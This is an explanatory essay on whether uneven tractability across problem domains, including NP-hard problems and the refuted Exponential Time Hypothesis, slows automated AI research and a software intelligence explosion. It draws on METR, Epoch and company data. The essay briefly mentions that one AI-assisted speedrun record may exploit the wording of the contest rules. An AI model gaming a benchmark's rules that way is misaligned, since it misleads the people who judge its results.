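# Does uneven tractability across problem domains limit automated AI research?

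## What would it mean for uneven tractability to slow AI research?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), by November 2026 AI companies were using agents, AI systems that work through many steps on their own, to write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also tested their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judged the results. This is usually called AI R&D automation, whether AI does some or all of the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it more loosely to include any use of AI that speeds up the work.

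Better AI can do more AI research, which in turn yields better AI. This feedback is the research loop. Many people call it "recursive self-improvement", but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that writers use the phrase for anything from the mere existence of feedback to growth that needs no humans.

AI systems handle some research problems far more readily than others. A problem is tractable when somebody has the resources to solve it, which may mean enough computing steps, enough experiments, or enough attempts for an AI with limited skill to succeed. Uneven tractability matters here only if better AI depends on solving the intractable problems. In that case, they could make the loop of AI improving AI run slower than the supply of chips would permit.

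### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent suspects that a language model would learn faster if it were trained on simple texts before difficult ones. The agent writes code to sort the training data, then trains two small models that differ only in the order of their data and compares how well they predict unseen text. If the model trained on sorted data predicts better, the agent repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, since a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. If the advantage holds, the company uses the new order in its next large training run. Such runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Staff and agents then test the finished model on programming, mathematics and research tasks. If it is better at research than the current agent, it replaces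 that agent and the process repeats.

Automated AI research uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Inference compute runs the agent while it reasons and writes. Experiment compute trains small models to test the idea. Companies often call these test runs "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Training compute is used for the large final run.

Final training runs account for a small part of AI companies' spending on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Because this spending includes chips that sit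 idle between experiments, experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed than of the money spent.

Those figures also predate the boom in agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson calculates that growth rate by valuing the researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers pay. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of any company's research budget that now goes to inference.

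Now suppose the sorted data lets a model reach the old level of performance with half the training compute. The trick then has a compute multiplier of 2, because it is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Multipliers of independent improvements compound, so ten modest ones of 1.2 each come to a little over 6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Single innovations applied after the main training run often gave more than a fivefold gain in particular domains, according to an analysis cited in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An idea's multiplier can also depend on how much compute is used. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language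 models, gives large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute, so a low-compute experiment can underestimate the value of a good idea.

Such improvements might keep the loop accelerating without new chips. Forethought, a research organisation, calls that outcome a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software and each doubling of software efficiency arrives sooner than the last. Full automation of research does not guarantee it. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, in which case each doubling would take longer than the last. Chan and colleagues list four factors that make such a slowdown more likely: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much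 those tasks would hold back progress.

### Four meanings of "tractable"

People use the word for at least four different things, and a problem can be tractable in one sense and hopeless in another.

The strictest meaning of tractability comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. It usually measures the worst case, meaning the number of computing steps needed for the hardest input of a given size. A problem is in the class P if some method solves every case in a number of steps no greater than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list is in P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomially many steps. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question, known as P versus NP.

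The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. It consists of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses that each contain three variables or their negations. The question is whether some choice of values makes at least one part of every clause true. Here is a case with four variables, a, b, c and d:

- a or b or c
- not-a or b or d
- not-b or c or not-d
- not-a or not-c or not-d
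- not-b or not-c or d

Setting a and d to true and b and c to false satisfies every clause. The first clause holds because a is true, the second because d is true, the third and fifth because b is false, and the fourth because c is false. Checking this takes at most fifteen steps. Setting every variable to true violates the fourth clause.

Finding a solution from scratch by trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, few enough to check on paper. Each clause rules out two, and no two clauses rule out the same one, so ten are eliminated and six solutions remain. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. There are faster methods than trying every combination. An OpenAI system refuted the Exponential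 Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). That result does not give a polynomial-time method, and P versus NP remains open.

A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, and nobody knows of one. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the general problem of scheduling a training run's operations across many chips to finish as early as possible when some operations must wait for others. AI engineers face this kind of scheduling problem all the time.

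The second meaning of tractability is how difficult the typical problems in a family are, which NP-hardness leaves open because it describes the family as a whole. Training a neural network, for example, means finding weights, the numbers inside the network, that fit the training data. Finding the best possible weights is NP-hard in general. Companies still train networks every day by repeatedly adjusting the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. They get weights that are good enough, on data that no adversary chose to make training hard.

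A third meaning is that some answers take more work to check than others. If an answer comes with a proof, a computer can verify the proof. An engineer can test a faster kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip, by running and timing it. A new architecture, the overall layout of a network, needs experiments, perhaps large ones. An idea for an architecture may take a minute to have and months to check, the reverse of 3-SAT, where a solution is hard to find but trivial to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking is easy, as in making inference more efficient, than in designing architectures. They base this on reasoning from first principles and ask for data.

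Lastly, problems differ in how well present AI happens to handle them. OpenAI measured this for its own agents in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents also completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If those coding tasks resemble the inference work that Cunningham and colleagues had in mind, being easy to check has not been enough to make them easy to do. These percentages don't follow from any theorem, and the next model may change them.

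### The argument, premise by premise

The case that uneven tractability slows AI research needs four premises.

1. AI's gains cluster in some classes of problem.
2. Progress in AI needs solutions to problems from the other classes.
3. Researchers cannot avoid those problems or put easier ones in their place.
4. More compute would not open them up.

Therefore the research loop runs slower than compute alone would allow.

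Premise 1 is the easiest to support, both from the record of where AI has and hasn't sped up discovery and from scores like OpenAI's. Such unevenness is older than AI research agents. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds in which, on very large datasets, close to half of the families had seen basically no gain in efficiency over several decades, while around a quarter had doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. The survey shows that a field can advance while many of its problems are stuck, but it can't show where AI will be strong, because human researchers produced that pattern.

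Complexity theory bears mainly on premise 2, and less directly than it may seem. A company mostly wants a schedule a few per cent better than last month's, so the NP-hardness of finding perfect schedules for the hardest workloads matters less to AI progress. Studies of random problems, and of the structure that makes some instances of hard problems easy, are more useful because they deal with cases that arise in practice.

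Premise 3 seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Cunningham and colleagues have a simple model of what happens when it holds. In the model, a training run splits its compute equally between two necessary processes, and AI improves only the second. A tenfold gain there cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, an overall multiplier of about 1.8, and no further gain on that process can push the multiplier past 2. Progress speeds up briefly, then stalls until someone improves the first process, which has become the bottleneck. This limit no longer applies if researchers find a design that doesn't need the first process, so the relevant evidence is how often research has found ways around problems it could not solve. Chan and colleagues mention one possible way around slow training runs, which is to keep improving an existing model with methods that need less compute instead of training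 a new one from the start.

Studies of experiments and how much extra chips speed them up are relevant to premise 4. Growth models start from the premises and estimate how large the slowdown would be.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably would not keep pace with those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. A speed-up like that makes a severe slowdown less plausible, but it doesn't refute the argument, because an automated research loop can accelerate and still run slower than its chips would allow. In July, METR had reviewed the candidate bottlenecks, including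 data, each use of compute, and AI skills that help with only some algorithms, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Would more chips fix it?

Premise 4 needs a test that distinguishes a hard problem from a shortage of hardware. The limit is compute if more chips would eliminate the extra time or the failures, and tractability if they wouldn't.

"More" compute has to mean a realistic amount, because any finite search ends if the computer is big enough. Ten times as many chips is a fair benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about two years. With that increase, a company with a thousand small, independent experiments in the queue would finish them in a tenth of the time, so its limit is compute. Tractability is the limit for a company trying every combination in a 3-SAT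 problem of 100 variables, because the same increase would let it handle only 103.

Extra compute can make up for some failures of skill but not others. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts. If a test can tell a right answer from a wrong one in a minute, more inference compute can make up for the lack of skill by allowing more attempts, and 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. It doesn't make up for the lack of skill if each attempt needs a large training run to check, or if the agent never finds the answer however often it tries.

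A shortage of compute is hardest to distinguish from a hard research problem when the delay comes from experiments. In the example of sorted training data, small models might not reliably show whether the trick works in a large one. The company could then train a large test model, which takes chips, or somebody could find a better way to predict large models from small ones, which is a research problem. The delay can be blamed on either, depending on which remedy one has in mind. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed largely for this reason. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has settled whether they must.

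Extra chips can shorten each step of a training run, but the steps can't all run at once because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If ten times as many chips would cut a three-month run to one month, limited compute accounts for two months of the wait. The remaining month is a limit of tractability, measured in experiment time.

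## Where has AI sped up discovery, and where has it not?

If AI's gains cluster in some kinds of problem, as the first premise holds, the public record of discoveries should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for this pattern in three areas: security flaws in software, results in mathematics, and optimisations, meaning changes that make an algorithm faster or its answers better. Discovery had accelerated sharply for security flaws and somewhat for mathematics, with no clear change for optimisations.

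The optimisation result matters most for the research loop because much of AI research consists of changing a program, running it, and keeping the change if a metric improves. It would be a serious problem for the loop if AI sped up everything except this kind of work. But two of METR's optimisation series that had been flat moved sharply by the end of October, so the finding already needs an update.

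METR counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, whether or not AI contributed to it. For each series, it looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might become visible. This method avoids having to judge how much of a discovery to credit to AI or how impressive a company's announcement is, but it can't identify the cause of a change in slope. Agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but expects that some mistakes remain.

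### Security flaws

Most software projects publish their security flaws as CVEs, entries in a shared public catalogue. METR's counts include the Firefox browser, Microsoft's products, and two widely used open-source tools, cURL (which transfers data) and OpenSSL (which encrypts it).

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Of these, linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
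| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18, perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

The increase is clear, but AI's share of it is uncertain. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 entries credit AI. Many finders may not mention their tools, or fear of AI-equipped attackers may have led companies to search harder with every method, including older ones.

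METR found less acceleration in the more severe categories of flaw. According to figures it quotes from the security firm VulnCheck, new CVEs rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10%. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come months or years after disclosure. The rise at cURL does include more serious flaws, with those rated above "Low" severity going from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026.

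### Mathematics

As of August, there was some evidence that AI had sped up mathematics, but it was mixed. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined about 70,000 arXiv papers from many fields and found that the number of theorems per paper had stayed flat. Brand also had AI agents review 4,800 proofs, and they found that errors had, if anything, become more common in 2025. Some were algebra mistakes that a language model could have caught before submission, so it seems that many mathematicians weren't yet using AI even to check their work.

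Lists of open problems are a better measure, at least if they were written before AI could solve any of the problems. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of about 100. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the first eight months of 2026, three more were at least partly solved, two of them by AI. That rate is higher, but it is based on only three problems.

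The problems Paul Erdős left behind are far more numerous, but their solutions are hard to date. The mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 changed from "open" to "solved" there between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some years earlier. METR instead dated solutions by the publication years of the papers Bloom cites. By those dates, solutions accelerated in 2024, which METR cannot explain well, and again in 2026, when many came from AI.

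The autumn's results made these measurement problems matter much less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had already presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced.

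djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put these months into historical perspective by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been open six months earlier and no longer were. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year saw four. Because the ranking follows mathematicians' own interest, it can't be full of obscure leftovers that nobody had tried. METR's "somewhat" was a fair description in August, but it no longer is.

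AI's results do not appear to be mostly counterexamples, which a machine can hunt for by brute search. Counterexamples make up 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Gains are uneven even within mathematics. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. OpenAI says each success took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute. A failure at that level of effort could mean that the problem is beyond the model's ability or only that it needed a longer run.

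In mathematics, too, some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Epoch AI keeps a set of open problems whose solutions a computer program can verify, including finding elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians want to know its solutions in whole numbers and fractions. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, so people compete to find curves of higher rank.

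### Optimisation

METR's cleanest data on optimisation over time comes from chess. An independent tester plays 20,000 games between each development version of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and the same older version, all on the same machine to remove the effect of faster hardware. Stockfish gained about 675 points on the Elo rating scale between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. A language model is credited in only one change, a July 2026 patch that made Stockfish 0.6% faster.

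Two data series track progress in mixed-integer programming, the task of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. Gurobi, which sells software for this, tests each new release on the same machine and the same problems. The four releases from 2022 to 2025 were faster than their predecessors by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, a combined speedup of about 1.4 times. Some algorithms of this type once doubled in speed every year, according to a 2013 survey that METR quotes. But Gurobi publishes only one release a year, so the 2025 figure is poor evidence about what AI can do in 2026. The second series comes from MIPLIB, a public library of such problems that records the best known answer to each. It has had 28 updates. The largest waves of improvements came in late 2019 and early 2020, and the pace has not risen since.

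The Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, has had too little activity to be informative, with no change to its leaderboard since October 2023.

AI has clearly contributed to the CIFAR-10 speedrun. Contestants train a network on a single chip to sort small images into ten categories, and the fastest to reach 94% accuracy wins. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, to roughly 2 seconds. That was a good result, though METR notes that it wasn't outstandingly large by the contest's historical standards. A later claim of 1.828 seconds was made with Anthropic's Fable model, but the organisers had not accepted it, and it may exploit the wording of the rules.

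METR's last two series have changed since August. One is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. An OpenAI model then lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a result included in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). This need not make AI training faster, because the exponent concerns the limit of ever larger tables, and a method with a better exponent can be slower at every size that anyone uses. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, though he expects some of the ideas to find uses eventually.

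The other is nanoGPT, which is the closest of the seven to real AI research.

### The nanoGPT record

In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By August, METR had counted five AI contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. Backlist (2026), a research news aggregator, lists a typical one from June, when an AI system cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

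That 3% is a bigger improvement than most human entries have made. Most records since January 2025 shortened the run by less than 2%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks one productive stretch into sixteen changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten were changes to the model or its training, such as removing a layer, and six were engineering changes, such as loading data in the background. Agents are well suited to this kind of progress because they can keep testing small changes.

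By the end of October, one entry that combined several changes had cut the record from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds, and a single idea, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), had then cut it to 6.7. The record time fell by a factor of about 2.7 from January 2025 to June 2026 and by a factor of about 12 in the following five months. The pace clearly increased, and METR's verdict on the series is out of date. The cause is less clear, because Brunborg presents the largest step as personal work and record times can't show how much an AI assistant helped.

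The machine's ordinary processors sat mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. For a given short sequence of tokens, the table lists which tokens came next and how often. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that recurs only occasionally, such as a famous line from *The Merchant of Venice*. On a handful of such passages, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and between 0.03 and 0.19 with them. But most of the overall gain comes from stock phrases and other ordinary text.

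Within the contest, the trick has a compute multiplier of about 6, but it would probably help an AI company much less. A model that trains for a few seconds gets through very little text, so a table built from 37 billion tokens supplies a lot of information it would otherwise lack. A commercial model trains on far more text over several months and has room to store what it learns. The record shows that a large gain was available on a problem many people had worked on for over two years, but it doesn't show that frontier models can gain as much.

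Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives some idea of how close agents come to matching human researchers. The company had 18 models work without human help on a version of the contest that concerns only the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Over 153 runs, the best model, Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, using almost nine days of agent time. Opus 5 came second with 53.6%, while GPT-5.5 managed 8.1%. Because models differ so widely, later ones may well close the rest of the gap.

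How the agents work may be more of a limit than their scores. Prime Intellect also studied their notes and about 10,000 logs of training runs, and found the agents very good at trying out settings and combining known methods, but poor at coming up with new ideas. To keep improving, they needed fresh human records to build on. Some spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Such an agent might find many of the 1% improvements but would be less likely to notice that half the machine was idle.

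### How a local gain shrinks

Speeding up one part of a system speeds up the whole by less. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its AI agent that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, the company's main AI model. The kernel that performs this multiplication became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

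If a kernel runs 23% faster, it finishes in 1/1.23 of the time, which saves about 19%. If that shortens the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1% each.

Such work is still useful, because a 1% saving on a very expensive run is worth having and agents can work on many kernels at once. Some changes also affect nearly everything. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check, and that the resulting improvements made generating text over 15% more efficient. Since AI research agents spend much of their compute generating text, most of a gain like that carries over to their research. But we can infer very little about the pace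 of AI research from percentage gains on individual kernels without knowing how much of the work they affect.

### Why do the gains differ?

METR suggests four possible reasons why discovery has sped up more in some areas than in others. People may spend more on AI in some areas, the problems may be harder for language models, discoverers may keep more of their results secret, or the data may be worse. Secrecy or bad data would make the unevenness look larger than it is. A lack of spending would last only until somebody paid, but difficulty could be a lasting obstacle to the loop.

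Having few data points can explain why the Hutter Prize, and perhaps Gurobi, show no speedup. But Stockfish has excellent measurements and they still show steady progress with no acceleration, so bad data can't be the explanation there. Secrecy doesn't explain it either, since Stockfish is open-source and its contributors have no obvious reason to hide a stronger chess engine.

For AI research itself, secrecy is much more plausible. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models gives away an advantage if it publishes. Some companies also restrict how outsiders can use their models for AI research. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the company limits the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining systems. The public record could therefore miss discoveries made inside companies and some that outsiders would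 have made with unrestricted models. If so, the research loop is running faster than METR's optimisation series suggest.

Heavy spending could explain the security figures. In April Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos Preview model to the search for vulnerabilities. Spending explains the mathematics results less well, because those results cost so little. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens for all ten of its August results would cost roughly $2,000. Leech and colleagues put the October results very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures would raise that to about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem.

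NanoGPT wasn't short of money either. Before the autumn records, the AI researcher Jerry Tworek joked about how many tokens people had used on it with "not much coming out of it yet". Lack of attention better explains slow progress on less popular problems. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whom METR cites, improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little compute. METR finds it puzzling that this hasn't led to faster progress generally. Perhaps few people have yet tried such a system on MIPLIB or Stockfish, and progress there could speed up quickly once somebody does.

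The remaining explanation is difficulty, which can be temporary. Models are weak at some tasks because their developers haven't trained them on those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of models. The exception was a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The record for the matrix-multiplication exponent shows the risk of reading too much into a lack of acceleration. In August the record consisted entirely of human proofs and showed no acceleration, but by October an AI had improved it by about fifty times as much as all human work since 2010.

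A more lasting difficulty may be that some answers are hard to check. In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's rule": the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Developers can let a model attempt a task millions of times and reinforce whatever worked, but only if a program can check each attempt. Epoch AI notes that the three measures with faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. Security flaws are also easy to verify, because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails.

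Optimisation fits Wei's rule less well. Programs are easy to time, yet most of the optimisation series were flat. METR observes that progress is usually easy to check in fields that measure it with a single number, so its study contains few problems that are hard to verify. Wei's rule can therefore explain little of the difference between METR's series. It may explain a larger difference, which METR could not plot, between all of these fields and the many kinds of research that have no such measure.

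AI does help a little with optimisation once improvements become small. A correct proof needs checking only once, but a change that makes a chess engine slightly stronger, or a training recipe 1% better, can easily get lost in random variation. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many trials. In chess the extra trials are games, which take little compute, but in AI research they can be training runs.

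If checking an idea takes a lot of time or resources only because nobody has written a good test, somebody can write one, and AI may help. The obstacle is more lasting if the only reliable test is a large training run. A better agent could choose more promising ideas and so waste fewer runs, but it would still have to wait for the runs it needed.

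## Does worst-case hardness cap how far AI can improve itself?

Complexity theory may contain mathematical limits on how far AI can improve itself. Unlike many of the difficulties that slow AI down today, these limits would not disappear with a better model. If better AI depends on solving NP-hard problems, each round of self-improvement could require far more computation than the one before, however good the AI doing the research. That would support premise 2, that progress needs solutions to intractable problems, and premise 4, because extra chips barely help when the computation required grows exponentially.

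### The argument from NP-hardness

Many problems in computer engineering are NP-hard. One is memory allocation, in which a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, decides which values will share a slot in the chip's small, fast memory. Two values can't share a slot if the program needs both at once. If each value is a dot and a line joins every two that clash, the task is to colour the dots with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This is the graph colouring problem. Another NP-hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points, variants of which arise in chip design.

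Suppose solving such a puzzle exactly takes 2ⁿ steps for n components. An AI that doubles its speed can handle n + 1 components in the time it used to need for n. Unless the extra component lets the AI double its speed again, the gains shrink with each round. The argument is strongest against a software intelligence explosion, since new chips would add speed without any improvement in the software.

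Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes a version of this argument. If P and NP differ, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and Yampolskiy concludes that better solutions to them will come from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. Having already solved a slightly different version of the problem doesn't help in general, because theorists have proved that re-optimising can be as hard as optimising from scratch. Yampolskiy also gives the example of an optimising compiler that processes its own code, which might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds.

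*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes a numerical version of the argument from the writer Ramez Naam. In one model, a team with a research ability of 1 can build an AI with an ability of 2, and the difficulty of building an AI grows with the square of its ability. The new AI does twice as much work as the team in the same time, so it can build a successor √2 times as able, with an ability of about 2.8. The next generation reaches 3.4, and no generation passes 4. If difficulty grew only in proportion to ability, ability would double with each generation, without limit. Whether progress levels off in the model depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that every generation has the same hardware.

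### How good are the replies?

NP-hardness concerns the hardest inputs, and engineers rarely have to solve those. Gwern points out that people have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and that programs routinely solve satisfiability problems in computer security and theorem proving. Some planning problems have millions of variables and clauses when translated into satisfiability problems, while trying every combination becomes hopeless at about 100 variables. This reply is well supported, but people use these programs where they work, and some randomly generated problems are far smaller and still extremely hard.

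Another reply is that a good approximation is usually enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A company that laid out its chips that well would gain almost nothing from a perfect layout. Yampolskiy's argument also has a gap here, because even if P and NP differ and exact solutions stay out of reach, it doesn't follow that today's approximations are the best that software can achieve on given hardware.

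Approximation doesn't always help, though, because some problems are NP-hard even to approximate. One is the closest vector problem, where the task is to find the point of a regular, many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, includes a proof that getting within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest distance is NP-hard, where n is the number of dimensions. That factor is close to 1 at ordinary sizes. For n = 1,000 it is 1.017, so a solution 2% worse than the best would fall outside it. Such theorems also concern the worst case, so they rule out less than they seem to.

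People disagree about how useful complexity theory remains as a guide after these replies. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that it has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results mostly concern fully general methods on ever larger inputs. In a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay, *complexity no bar to ai*, a commenter argued that complexity is still a decent heuristic, since sorting a list has low complexity and is easy in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics has high complexity and is hard. The commenter added that the best guide is the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. That seems right, and it makes the argument from NP-hardness much harder to complete. Its defenders would have to show that typical cases of some problem that AI research can't avoid take a lot of computation even to approximate, which neither Yampolskiy nor Naam does.

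An AI could also improve itself by replacing a hard problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way but do well once somebody paints lines on the floor. Similarly, an engineer who can't find the perfect memory allocation can rewrite the program so that fewer values conflict. Whether researchers can always make such a substitution is a question about premise 3. Complexity theory can't settle it, because a theorem about one problem doesn't show which other problems would serve the same purpose.

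Finally, present software may be far from any limit. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two programs in the same class can differ in speed by a factor of a thousand. Yampolskiy grants this as well. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, so the software of 2019 was not close to optimal, though this doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

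Anyone who wants to use complexity theory to predict a slowdown needs to know how hard the hard problems are. Knowing that P and NP differ would not be enough, because 3-SAT might still have an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

For a quarter of a century, computer scientists filled the gap with a conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. ETH still allows methods much faster than trying every combination. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that replaces 2ⁿ with about 1.618ⁿ, multiplied by the length of the formula.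 With 100 variables and 400 clauses, a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would finish in roughly eleven days, instead of the 40,000 years needed to try every combination. But the running time is still exponential, and it doubles with every 1.44 additional variables.

The strong version, SETH, implies ETH and concerns k-SAT, in which each clause may contain up to k variables instead of three. SETH is the conjecture that savings over exhaustive search vanish as k grows. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

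Theorists have used the two conjectures to derive hundreds, perhaps thousands, of results of the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least a certain number of steps". These results seemed to show where algorithms could not improve, and some people who expected self-improvement to slow down cited strong versions of the hypothesis as evidence.

### How ETH fell

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute both conjectures. For n variables and m clauses, OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k, in time

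(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The first factor is a polynomial. In the second, O stands for a constant, and n is also multiplied by log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. Without the constant, and with logarithms to base 2, this multiplier is about 1.05 for n = 1,000, 0.66 for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for n = 2^10,000. Because it keeps shrinking towards zero, the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every positive c, and ETH is false.

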